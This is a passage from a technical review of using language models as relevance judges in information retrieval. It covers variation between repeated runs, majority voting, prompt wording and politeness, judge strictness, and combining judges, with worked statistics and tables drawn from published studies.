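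## Variation between repeated runs

A judge is repeatable if it returns the same label every time it is given the same prompt and document, and many judges are not. Haldar and Hockenmaier call repeatability self-reliability, and researchers who study human raters call it intra-rater reliability. A lack of repeatability is separate from position bias because the prompt does not change between calls.

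### Why identical calls give different labels

A language model does not produce a label directly. It gives every possible next word a score, turns the scores into probabilities, and a program then picks a word. The sampling temperature $T$ controls how much chance enters the pick. If $z_i$ is the score of label $i$, its probability is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If a model at temperature 1 gives "relevant" a probability of 70% and "not relevant" 30%, the split becomes 84 to 16 at temperature 0.5 and 94 to 6 at 0.3. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable label. OpenAI's GPT models accept values from 0 to 2 and use 1 by default, according to *Judge AI* (2026). The UMBRELA judge runs at temperature 0 and returns only a score. A judge that writes out its reasoning first can vary more, because one different word early in the reasoning can lead to a different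 argument and a different label.

Temperature 0 removes the deliberate randomness but not all of the variation. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Rounding to three digits at each step, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the grouping and the hardware can change the order of the additions from one call to the next. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change the judgment when two labels are almost tied or when long reasoning contains many near-ties.

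Some providers let the user fix the seed, the number that starts the random generator. It is unsafe to assume, as *Judge AI* did, that calls with the same seed, prompt and settings should return the same output. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o mini as its judge at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, and its results still varied between runs. *MARO* (2026) cites work in which variation under supposedly deterministic settings was large enough to change how models ranked.

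Variation between runs at temperature 0 is usually small, at least outside retrieval. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran 12 models with three prompts five times each, and agreement between runs never fell below 95.54%. Small models such as Gemma 2 9B were more consistent than GPT-4o. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same score in all three runs for 94% of items, and raising the temperature to 0.3 changed little. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) ran each judge five times at temperature 0 and found that the verdicts were consistent, even though models' written text can vary at that setting.

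Labels that stay the same across runs at temperature 0 can hide uncertainty. A document with a 70% probability of "relevant" gets that label on every call, as does one with a 99% probability, so the labels don't show the user which judgment is less certain.

A provider can also replace the model behind an unchanged name. Unlike random noise, this gives every later label the same new biases. If a team labels one search system's results in March and another's in June, a silent update can look like a difference between the systems, and repeating the June runs won't reveal it. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) uses a judge with openly published weights, partly so that others can reproduce its scores without depending on a company's service. A team that has to use a commercial model can request a dated version where one exists, save its labels, and periodically relabel a fixed sample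 of documents. If two runs in the same week differ on 4% of that sample and the March and June runs differ on 15%, the judge has probably changed.

### Unsteady verdicts, steady totals

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports the worst consistency between runs. The study ran three open models three times each at temperature 0.6: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 3 32B and a Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. On MT-bench, a chat benchmark, the judge reads two conversations and picks the better one or calls a tie. Agreement between the three runs of the same model, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.265 for Llama, 0.507 for the Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs and 0.563 for Qwen 3. Researchers commonly ask for at least 0.8.

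Qwen, the most consistent model, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. In the other 38.7%, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagreed, so on average two runs of Qwen disagreed on between 26% and 39% of cases.

Alpha depended heavily on the task. When the same models marked a summary as consistent or inconsistent with its source article, alpha was 0.326 for Llama, 0.628 for the DeepSeek model and 0.788 for Qwen. Running the judges up to ten times did not change alpha noticeably. This is expected because alpha estimates how much any two runs differ, and extra runs make that estimate more precise but don't make the judge steadier.

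The results in *ListQA* are much more reassuring. It contains 9,045 questions whose answers are lists, such as the awards a film won. A program pairs each item in a model's answer with an item in the reference answer, and the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, decides whether the two match. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran scored the answers of three models five times each at temperature 0.7, slightly higher than in *Rating Roulette*.

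| Model that wrote the answers | Answers with the same score in all five runs | Lowest and highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.3% | 0.3465 to 0.3473 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 0.2794 to 0.2811 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.9% | 0.2526 to 0.2536 |

No total changed by more than 0.0017 between runs, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were 0.067 apart, so rerunning this judge would not change which model came first.

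The tasks explain part of the contrast. Deciding whether "NE Patriots" and "New England Patriots" name the same team is easier than deciding which of two conversations is better. Many *ListQA* answers are also easy to grade. About 39% of Opus 4.6's answers scored zero, and an entirely wrong answer will tend to score zero again. If all of those stayed at zero, the 13.7% of answers whose score changed are about 22% of the remaining answers.

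Averaging over many items also reduces the variation between runs, because it divides the standard deviation of independent noise by the square root of the number of items, which is about 95 for 9,045 items. A standard deviation of 0.05 per item becomes about 0.0005 for the average, and five runs would then typically span about 0.0012, close to what Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran observed. The chat verdicts would average out too. With only two possible verdicts, the rate at which two runs contradict each other is twice the variance, so a 26% contradiction rate means a standard deviation of about 0.36 per verdict. Over 1,000 verdicts, that leaves noise of about one percentage point in a win rate.

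A stable overall score is weak evidence that individual labels are stable. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) ran its article-labelling program ten times at a temperature above 0 and found that the standard deviation of its agreement with the reference labels was less than five percentage points. The program may have given nearly the same labels each time, as the paper concludes, but it could also have made a similar number of errors on different articles in each run.

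Variation between runs matters more for results on single queries than for averages over many queries. An nDCG@10 averaged over 50 queries uses 500 labels for each system. If a label varies between runs by 0.3 grades, the average of the 500 labels varies by 0.013, but the average of the ten labels for one query varies by 0.095. This can mislead anyone who looks up the queries on which a system failed.

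### Repeat runs on relevance labels

Neither *Rating Roulette* nor *ListQA* concerns retrieved documents, and comparable figures for relevance labels are scarce. Retrieval researchers have looked more at other sources of unreliability. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) lists the choice of model, prompt wording and document order.

The closest thing to a repeat run is in the collection of labels that Rahmani and colleagues released. One team submitted three sets of labels from Llama 3 8B, made with the same type of prompt and named identically except for the final digit. The names suggest repeat runs but do not prove it. Overall agreement with the human labels was almost the same for all three sets, between 0.3812 and 0.3821, but the sets could still contain mistakes on different documents.

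Two studies measured how well a model's labels agreed with human labels at different temperatures. *Exploring Large Language Models for Relevance Judgments in Tetun* (2024), on a language of Timor-Leste, found nearly the same kappa for Llama 3 70B at temperature 0 (0.2634) and 0.5 (0.2594). *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?* (2024) found that ChatGPT's labels for a TREC conversational search collection agreed best with assessors' labels at temperature 0 in every setting. Neither result shows how often a label changes when the judge runs again.

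Indirect evidence shows that the labels vary between runs. When Korikov and colleagues judged legal passages one per prompt, averaging 15 labels worked clearly better than using one, which could not have happened if the labels were identical. Comparisons of two documents may vary less, since the models that Vardasbi and colleagues tested on easy pairs nearly always gave the same answer on every run in at least one of the two orders.

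### What repetition buys

Take a judge that labels a certain document relevant on 70% of calls. Two calls contradict each other if the first says relevant and the second does not, or the reverse, which happens 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. Now let the program call the judge five times and keep the majority label. The majority is "relevant" if at least three of the five calls are:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.7^3\,0.3^2+\binom{5}{4}0.7^4\,0.3+0.7^5=0.837$$

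Two such majority votes contradict each other 2 × 0.837 × 0.163 = 27% of the time. Five times as many calls have removed only about a third of the contradictions. The gain depends on how firmly the judge leans:

| Share of single calls that say "relevant" | Contradictions, one call | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| 70% | 42.0% | 27.3% | 9.5% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 0.2% | below 0.1% |

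Voting over repeated calls produces a stable label when the judge clearly leans one way, but for documents near the boundary between labels, a vote over 15 calls is barely more repeatable than a single call.

A majority vote also makes the judge's more common answer even more common, whether or not it is right. If people consider the document above not relevant, a single call gives the right label 30% of the time and a majority of five only 16%. Voting helps overall only if the judge is right more often than not on most documents. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested this on the summaries using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries.

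| Model | One run, average | Majority of three runs | Sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Three votes added between 1.2 and 2.5 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that switching sampling off hurts accuracy, but the evidence is weak because the losses, 0.2 to 0.7 points, are no larger than the standard deviation between single runs of the same model. It is safer to conclude that switching sampling off makes a judge repeatable but not more accurate.

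Averaging keeps information that a vote throws away. Fifteen calls that return "relevant" nine times and fifteen that return it fourteen times produce the same majority label, but their averages are 0.60 and 0.93, so a program can still rank one document above the other. For $m$ independent calls on one document, the expected squared error of the average label is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

where $b$ is the judge's lasting error on that document and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between calls. The second term falls to a fifth with five calls and the first does not move. The calls also have to differ. At temperature 0 nearly all of them return the same label, so repeating them buys almost nothing unless the program changes something else, such as the order of the documents in a batch or the model.

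For estimating an average over many documents, labelling more documents is usually better than repeating calls on the same ones. Suppose errors that persist across repeated calls vary between documents with a standard deviation of 0.6 grades, and calls on the same document vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 500 calls, labelling 500 documents once gives an average with a standard error of about 0.035, while labelling 100 documents five times gives 0.064.

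*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) shows that scores can vary little between runs and still be unreliable, though it tested conference papers rather than search results. GPT-4o mini read the abstracts of 11,513 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and scored each from 1 to 10 in three runs at temperature 0.3. A paper's score had an average standard deviation of only 0.23 across runs. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of all variation in the scores that comes from real differences between papers, was still a poor 0.417, because the scores differed so little between papers that even this small noise was large by comparison. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, averaging five runs would raise that reliability to about 0.78.

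They then averaged up to five runs on a sample of 230 papers. The rank correlation with human reviewers' scores rose from 0.396 with one run to 0.482 with five. This is plausible for a judge that uses few distinct scores, because averaging breaks ties, and it should also hold for relevance labels on a four-grade scale. But kappa for the decision to accept or reject, with 6 as the passing score, was 0.046 with one run and never rose above 0.052. In an earlier run on the same sample, 97% of the scores had fallen between 6 and 8, so the judge passed almost every paper, including most of those that reviewers had scored below 6. Averaging doesn't correct scores that are all too high. Moving the passing score so that the judge rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers raised kappa to 0.288 with one run and 0.296 with five.

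## Prompt wording, choice of model and strictness

If a judge's labels are all too high, repeating the call does not correct them. The size of the error depends on the model, the wording of the prompt and the people whose labels serve as the reference. All three can change without affecting the judge's ability to recognise a good document.

### Strictness and discrimination

*Strictness* is how high or low a judge's labels are overall, compared with human labels. The simplest way to measure it is to subtract the average human label from the judge's average label for the same documents. If the difference is positive, the judge is lenient. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell better documents from worse ones. A judge that graded every document half a grade higher than people did would be lenient but would discriminate perfectly.

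Kappa depends on both how a judge orders documents by relevance and how strict it is. Suppose people call 20 of 100 documents relevant, and a judge ranks all 100 from most to least relevant and calls everything above a cut-off relevant. If a new prompt moves the cut-off without changing the order, kappa can still change.

| Documents the judge calls relevant | People agree on | Overall agreement | Kappa |
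|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18 | 76% | 0.45 |
| 22 | 14 | 86% | 0.58 |
| 8 | 7 | 86% | 0.44 |

Kappa rises and then falls although the order of the documents never changes. A judge that ranked all 20 relevant documents first but labelled 40 documents relevant would have a kappa of 0.55, so it would look worse than the flawed judge with the better cut-off. If a new prompt raises kappa, researchers should therefore compare the average labels before concluding that the prompt improved the judge.

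Ranking search systems depends mostly on how well the judge tells more relevant documents from less relevant ones, although leniency can sometimes reverse a comparison between two systems. Strictness matters more when the labels are used directly, for instance to train a search engine or to estimate how many queries get a good answer.

### Seventy-two prompts for the same tasks

*A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) tests how much prompt wording matters. Fifteen people who had published on information retrieval and 15 language models each wrote three prompts from the same guideline: one for a yes-or-no label, one for a grade from 0 to 3, and one for choosing the better of two passages. Three people and three models produced unusable prompts, which left 72 prompts from 24 writers. GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.2 3B and Mistral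 7B then ran them at temperature 0 on passages from TREC 2020 and 2021.

The table gives the average agreement with human labels, with the variance in brackets. Agreement is kappa for the first two tasks. For pairs, it is the share in which the judge saw the passages in both orders and chose the one with the higher human grade each time.

| Judge | Prompts by | Grades 0 to 3 | Yes or no | Pairs |
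|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | models | 0.215 (0.001) | 0.434 (0.003) | 0.849 (0.000) |
| GPT-4o | people | 0.215 (0.001) | 0.270 (0.098) | 0.578 (0.139) |
| LLaMA 3.2 | models | 0.033 (0.002) | 0.303 (0.010) | 0.439 (0.066) |
| LLaMA 3.2 | people | 0.102 (0.003) | 0.167 (0.041) | 0.330 (0.073) |
| Mistral | models | 0.008 (0.004) | 0.405 (0.001) | 0.574 (0.014) |
| Mistral | people | 0.004 (0.005) | 0.243 (0.051) | 0.442 (0.073) |

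Arabzadeh and Clarke conclude that graded labels are highly sensitive to prompt wording and that yes-or-no labels and pairwise judgments are the least sensitive. Their own figures mostly contradict this, because graded labels have the lowest variance in four of the six rows of their table. For GPT-4o with human-written prompts, the standard deviation is about 0.03 for graded labels, 0.31 for yes-or-no labels and 0.37 for pairwise judgments.

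The conclusion is easier to defend for the two small models, because their graded kappas are so close to zero that even a small variance is relatively large. That argument does not apply to GPT-4o, whose graded kappa of 0.215 barely changed between prompts.

GPT-4o's large variances probably come from a few prompts that failed outright. If eight of the twelve human-written prompts had scored 0.85 on pairs and four had scored 0, the average would be 0.57 and the variance 0.16, close to the reported 0.578 and 0.139. A prompt scores 0 if, for example, the model always picks the passage in the same position, because every pair then counts as a tie. For yes-or-no labels, a variance of 0.098 around an average of 0.270 is possible only if some prompts had a kappa above about 0.6 or below zero. A kappa below zero is more likely, since the model-written prompts clustered around 0.43. A prompt that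 confused the meanings of 0 and 1 would produce a negative kappa.

If this is right, careful rewording of a working prompt gains little, and the main risk is a broken prompt that nobody notices, which a few dozen passages with human labels would be enough to catch. The same idea would also explain why model-written prompts looked better on yes-or-no labels and pairs, since their wording was more uniform and fewer of them may have failed.

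The rows for different judges are not strictly comparable, because the small models graded every passage, while GPT-4o graded at most ten passages per grade for each query to save money. GPT-4o's sample therefore had a more even mix of grades, and kappa depends on that mix.

UMBRELA's prompt was among the best for graded labels with all three judges. Arabzadeh and Clarke suspect that it works because it divides relevance into aspects such as the searcher's intent and the passage's trustworthiness. On LLaMA 3 8B, Farzi and Dietz compared UMBRELA with a basic prompt that leaves out both aspects and asks for an explanation before the label. Four-grade kappa differed between the two prompts by at most 0.014 on each of three TREC collections.

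They conclude that slight differences in wording do not noticeably change quality, which is true of kappa but not of tau. On TREC 2019 the basic prompt's tau was 0.786 and UMBRELA's was 0.894, so the basic prompt put about 11% of the pairs of search systems in the wrong order and UMBRELA about 5%. On TREC 2020 the basic prompt had the higher tau, 0.901 to 0.870. Wording can therefore matter for ranking systems, but neither prompt is reliably better.

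### Politeness and strictness

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, kept the grading instructions identical character for character and changed only the text around them. They wrote that text at five levels of politeness, from rude to effusively grateful, with three paraphrases per level. The bluntest version told the model not to waste the user's time with explanations. The test set had 3,498 query–passage pairs from TREC 2019 and 2020. Five cheaper models judged every pair twice, and three flagship models judged a fixed 40% of them.

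Zhang and Li expected tone to affect agreement by making a judge stricter or more lenient. They write $\bar s_\ell$ for a judge's average label at politeness level $\ell$, $\bar s_3$ for its average at the neutral level, and $\bar s_q$ for the average human label. Then

$$\Delta=\bar s_3-\bar s_q,\qquad D(\ell)=\bar s_\ell-\bar s_3,\qquad A(\ell)=\lvert\Delta+D(\ell)\rvert-\lvert\Delta\rvert$$

$\Delta$ is the judge's leniency in a neutral tone, and $D(\ell)$ is the shift that a different tone causes. Their sum is the judge's leniency in the new tone. The alignment change $A(\ell)$ is therefore negative when the new tone brings the judge's average closer to the human one, and kappa should then rise.

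If a judge is 0.5 grades too lenient and a rude prompt lowers its labels by 0.2, then $A=0.3-0.5=-0.2$ and kappa should rise. If another judge is 0.5 grades too strict, the same shift gives $A=0.7-0.5=+0.2$ and kappa should fall. This could explain why earlier studies of other tasks disagreed on whether rude prompts help.

The table gives each judge's kappa with a neutral tone and how much it changes at the two extremes. This version of kappa penalises an error in proportion to its size, so its values cannot be compared with UMBRELA's exact-match figures.

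| Judge | Neutral | Rudest | Most deferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.430 | +0.054 | +0.053 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.327 | +0.006 | −0.003 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.434 | −0.001 | −0.010 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.486 | −0.008 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.441 | +0.013 | −0.047 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.374 | +0.001 | −0.008 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.497 | +0.011 | −0.012 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.445 | −0.023 | −0.006 |

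Only DeepSeek responded to tone in a regular way. With a neutral tone, its labels were 0.543 grades higher than people's, and both extremes of tone made it stricter, which raised its kappa. Against a more generous set of human labels, the same shift could have lowered it. Gemini 3.5 Flash's drop came from a single deferential paraphrase, which cut its kappa from 0.45 to 0.27. The other two paraphrases at that level were just as polite and caused no such drop.

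Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only judge that reasons at length before it answers, used 120% more reasoning tokens with rude prompts than with neutral ones, and its agreement was lowest with rude prompts. With neutral prompts, the other seven judges were all more lenient than people.

Across those seven judges and four non-neutral tones, the alignment change and the change in kappa had a rank correlation of −0.80, as the formula predicts. But both quantities come from the same labels, so chance fluctuations in those labels could produce a correlation. To address this, Zhang and Li split the queries in half, computed the alignment change on one half and the change in kappa on the other, then swapped the halves. The correlation was still −0.68 (p = 0.019). Strictness is therefore a good but unproven explanation of tone's effect. The rude wrappers also discouraged the judges from giving explanations,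 so tone was not the only thing that changed.

Tone had much less effect on rankings built from the labels, where the largest average change in nDCG@10 was 0.011. However, Kendall's tau between a judge's ranking in a given tone and its ranking in neutral tone ranged from 0.743 to 0.947. The two measures differ because nDCG@10 covers only the first ten places and does not change when two equally good passages swap, while tau counts every swap. A stable nDCG is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is stable.

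In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) gave six models five assessor roles, including a subject expert and a fact-checker who marks down unsupported claims. The labels usually stayed close to those from the plain UMBRELA prompt. The roles mostly changed how strict the judge was or how much evidence it required, and seldom turned a relevant document into an irrelevant one. The larger models ranked search systems consistently across roles, and the smaller ones less consistently.

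Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, report that telling a model to act as a disagreeable person brings its labels closer to human ones. DeepSeek-V3's kappa on the TREC 2023 labels rose from 0.275 to 0.308, and GPT-4o mini's on TREC 2019 rose from 0.246 to 0.283. Chen and colleagues suggest that a critical attitude helps the model distinguish between grades. A simpler explanation is that the instruction lowers the model's labels, which raises kappa if the model was already too lenient. Comparing the average labels with and without the instruction would help separate the two explanations.

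### Overrating

Yu and colleagues also had the four small open models from their swapped-pair tests grade single passages with versions of the UMBRELA prompt. On TREC 2019 and 2020, the models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than humans did and 5% to 12% lower. The table gives the TREC 2020 results.

| Model | Grade too high | Grade too low | Average excess | Four-grade kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
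| Gemma 3 4B | 66.5% | 5.4% | 0.90 | 0.088 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.1% | 8.0% | 0.69 | 0.149 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.1% | 7.5% | 0.65 | 0.140 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 44.6% | 6.6% | 0.52 | 0.235 |

Yu and colleagues see a systematic bias towards high grades. The mix of passages accounts for part of it. People gave 68% of the TREC 2020 passages a 0, the lowest grade, so a judge can only err upwards on those. A judge that picked one of the four grades at random would grade 62% of all the passages too high and 13% too low, and its average grade would be 0.98 above the human average. Gemma's results are fairly close to that. When a judge is this weak, its high grades may reflect poor ability to tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones more than a generous standard.

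Most errors were mild. The models often gave a 1 or a 2 to a passage that people had graded 0, but rarely a 3. When the models gave only yes-or-no labels, they overrated 19% to 45% of passages, and kappa was higher for every model.

The models' label probabilities were almost no help in finding errors. With grades 2 and 3 counted as relevant, Gemma's average probability on TREC 2019 was 0.987 when it correctly called a passage relevant and 0.989 when it did so wrongly. The largest gap between correct and incorrect labels for any model was about 0.05. Sending a person only the low-probability labels would therefore miss most of these models' mistakes. Confidence that a model states in words may be more informative. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on the labels and stated confidence of eleven simulated personalities, and its accuracy fell when they removed the confidence figures.

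### Length and shared words

Yu and colleagues also tested which features of a passage raise its label. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite passages in the active voice, in the passive voice, as a summary and in a longer version, and kept only rewrites that the same model rated as equal in meaning. The active and passive versions had nearly identical effects. Every model gave summaries lower labels. Lengthening a passage tended to raise its label if it had started low and could lower it if it had started high.

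The result for summaries is more convincing, though a summary may lose a detail that the checking model missed. The result for longer versions could be mostly noise. A passage that starts at 0 can only move up and one that starts at 3 only down, so any rewrite that disturbs the labels will produce this pattern.

The second test used passages that both people and the model had called irrelevant, with one of three kinds of sentence added at the beginning. For the query "do goldfish grow", the first sentence answered the question without using its words. The second mentioned the words "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of word grouping and said nothing about fish. The third was the query itself.

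- **Answer without the query's words.** Most models gave a 1 or a 2 and rarely a 3. Yu and colleagues read this as a failure to recognise meaning, but UMBRELA's own scale assigns a 2 to an answer hidden among other material, so a 2 is correct.
- **Query words without an answer.** This raised the labels of some models, above all Gemma's. Qwen mostly stayed at 0.
- **The query itself.** Gemma gave a 3 to most of the irrelevant passages. Mistral and Qwen were much harder to fool.

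These errors depend on the document, so changing the cut-off between grades cannot remove them. They also differ greatly between models of similar size, so the test is worth running on any new judge. It needs no human labels beyond a set of passages already known to be irrelevant.

### The same prompt on different models

Farzi and Dietz ran the UMBRELA prompt on four models and took the results for a fifth, GPT-4o, from the original UMBRELA tests. The table gives four-grade kappa against human labels and tau between the rankings of search systems.

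| Model | Kappa, 2020 | Tau, 2020 | Kappa, 2023 | Tau, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.351 | 0.943 | 0.308 | 0.911 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.358 | 0.940 | 0.262 | 0.929 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 0.247 | 0.911 | 0.233 | 0.946 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.115 | 0.870 | 0.187 | 0.931 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.036 | 0.717 | 0.062 | 0.868 |

FLAN-T5's tau stayed high on TREC 2023 but fell to 0.717 on TREC 2020. A weak judge can rank systems well on one collection and badly on another, so a good tau on one collection is not enough to justify using it. Farzi and Dietz note that FLAN-T5 does better with shorter prompts, which reached a tau between 0.81 and 0.88 in their earlier work. Some of its weakness therefore comes from a poor match between prompt and model.

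Part of the difference between models comes from unreadable answers rather than judgment. LLaMA 3 8B failed to return a readable score for 1.6% to 1.9% of passages, and the program recorded those as 0. This default unintentionally makes the judge slightly stricter. Marking these labels as missing and asking the model again would avoid the problem.

Two models can also disagree systematically. In *When LLMs Disagree* (Ingram, Banerjee and Fox, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B used the same prompt to decide whether 46,573 research abstracts contributed to certain United Nations development goals. The models agreed in 83.6% of cases (kappa 0.467). A simple classifier that saw only the words of a disputed abstract could often tell which model had accepted it. For the energy goal, Llama favoured abstracts on grids and infrastructure, and Qwen favoured battery chemistry. The abstracts have no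 human labels, so neither model is known to be right. Switching models would still change which kinds of research count as relevant, and repeating the calls to one model would not reveal this.

### How strict judges are in practice

Rahmani and colleagues released 42 sets of labels from the LLMJudge challenge. All of them cover the same 4,423 query–passage pairs from TREC 2023, so the judges' strictness is easy to compare. The average human label was 0.90. Based on the counts of each grade, 26 of the 42 judges had a higher average and 16 had a lower one. Here are six of the judges.

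| Judge | Model | Average label | Kappa | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four criteria | Llama 3 8B | 1.46 | 0.183 | 0.948 |
| Bing-style prompt | GPT-4 | 1.03 | 0.229 | 0.918 |
| Bing-style prompt | Llama 3 8B | 1.02 | 0.188 | 0.944 |
| UMBRELA | GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.286 | 0.901 |
| Relevance filter, then three scores | GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.239 | 0.897 |
| Fine-tuned on older TREC labels | Llama 3 8B | 0.50 | 0.176 | 0.952 |

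The two judges with the highest tau in the challenge were the most lenient and the strictest in this table, almost a full grade apart. Both used the same 8-billion-parameter model, so the prompt and the training changed its strictness much more than its ranking of systems. The Llama judge with the Bing-style prompt never gave a 3, but its tau was still 0.944.

All seven judges built on GPT-4o were stricter than the human assessors, and all six built on GPT-3.5 were more lenient, so not all language models overrate documents. UMBRELA with GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors here but more lenient than NIST's assessors at TREC 2024. The two comparisons used slightly different prompts, but also different assessors, queries and documents.

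In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) found a similar split on 120 queries over Wikipedia articles. Some models called too many articles relevant, while larger and more modern ones called too few. This is partly due to how the collection was labelled. Human assessors highlighted every relevant passage, and an article counted as relevant if it contained even one. In the 2009 half of the collection, 69% of the relevant articles had exactly one highlighted passage. Saha and colleagues found that models struggle when only a small part of a long article is useful. A judge that overlooks such a passage will look strict, although its real problem is telling relevant articles from irrelevant ones.

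A judge's strictness is thus relative to a particular set of human labels, so an estimate from one collection may not hold for another. Correcting for it requires some human labels from the collection being judged.

### Splitting relevance into criteria

Grading parts of relevance separately might make a judge depend less on its own interpretation of "relevant". *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) describes the method behind the most lenient judge in the table above. The model grades a passage from 0 to 3 on four criteria, each in a separate call: how exactly it answers the query, how much of it is about the query, whether it is on the same subject, and whether it gives useful background. In a fifth call, the model receives the query, the passage and the four grades, and returns the label. A cheaper variant replaces the fifth call with a program that adds up the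 four grades and converts the sum to a label: 10 to 12 becomes a 3, 7 to 9 a 2, 5 or 6 a 1, and anything less a 0.

The table compares tau for UMBRELA, before the arrow, with tau for the five-call method.

| Model | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 | TREC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.862 → 0.923 | 0.717 → 0.867 | 0.868 → 0.924 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.894 → 0.871 | 0.870 → 0.871 | 0.931 → 0.952 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 0.869 → 0.856 | 0.911 → 0.927 | 0.946 → 0.952 |

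The method clearly helps the smallest model, but the two larger ones show only small gains and losses. It is also unclear whether combining the criteria is what helps. With LLaMA 3 8B, a single question about exactness reached a tau of 0.905 on TREC 2020 and 0.891 on TREC 2019, better than all four criteria together on both collections. Farzi and Dietz prefer the full set because no smaller set is consistently better, but that is a modest benefit for a method that needs five calls instead of one and took 5.4 times as long as UMBRELA on LLaMA 3 8B.

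The criteria made the judge more lenient without making it more accurate. On TREC 2023, LLaMA 3 8B gave a grade of 2 to half of all passages, while people gave that grade to 18%. Its label was at least two grades off for 1,009 of 4,412 passages, and 92.2% of those labels were too high. Its kappa, 0.183, was about the same as UMBRELA's on the same model.

Farzi and Dietz argue that the leniency affects all search systems equally and so does little harm to their ranking. That holds for nDCG@10 but not for mean average precision, which treats each document as either relevant or not. On TREC 2019, the rank correlation between the human and automatic orderings of systems was 0.972 for nDCG@10 and 0.349 for mean average precision. Adding up the grades raised the correlation for mean average precision to 0.671. That variant used thresholds tuned on human labels, and its average label on TREC 2023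 was 0.94, close to the human average of 0.90. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the tuned thresholds.

A second criteria-based method has had more mixed results. In *TRUE*, Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025) gave a reasoning model samples of labelled passages and had it write rules for each grade, covering intent, coverage, specificity, accuracy and usefulness. With LLaMA 3 8B, the resulting prompt beat all the simpler prompts on TREC 2019, with a tau of 0.921. On the TREC 2023 data, tau fell to 0.556, or 0.701 when the model reasoned first, against 0.931 for UMBRELA. Some of that gap may come from testing on different data, because the label counts listed in *TRUE* for TREC 2023 nearly match the challenge's development set, while the figures for the other prompts come from its test set. Even so, rules that a model writes from a few examples may fit those examples better than they fit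 a new collection.

### Combining several judges

Another remedy is to let different models or prompts label the same document and combine their labels. Suppose $K$ judges have biases $b_1,\dots,b_K$. Their lasting errors on single documents each have variance $\sigma^2$, and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$. The average label then has

$$\text{bias}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}b_k,\qquad \text{variance of the error}=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}$$

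Combining different judges can reduce errors that repeated calls to one judge cannot, but only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. With three judges, the variance falls to a third of a single judge's if their errors are uncorrelated, and to two thirds if the correlation is 0.5. Bias cancels only if some judges are lenient and others strict.

*JudgeBlender* (Rahmani, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2024) tested panels of judges on the LLMJudge data. One panel used three small open models, each with a different prompt, and another used one model with three prompts. Each panel's label was the majority vote, with ties settled by averaging.

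| | Kappa | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Three models: each alone | 0.083, 0.188, 0.245 | 0.927, 0.944, 0.935 |
| Three models: combined | 0.255 | 0.961 |
| One model: each prompt alone | 0.047, 0.174, 0.237 | 0.904, 0.913, 0.914 |
| One model: prompts combined | 0.240 | 0.953 |

Both panels beat their best member, and the panel of three models reached a higher tau than any of the 42 entries in the challenge. But the gains were small. Kappa rose by at most 0.01 over the best member, and the rise in tau from 0.944 to 0.961 comes from about five of the 595 possible pairs among the 35 search systems. The paper reports five ways of combining the labels, which gave the three-model panel taus from 0.940 to 0.961 on this one collection of 25 queries.

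All four scores for the panel member listed as Gemma 7B are identical, to the fourth decimal, to those of a challenge entry that used Llama 3 8B. If the paper mislabelled that member, the panel was less varied than it appears.

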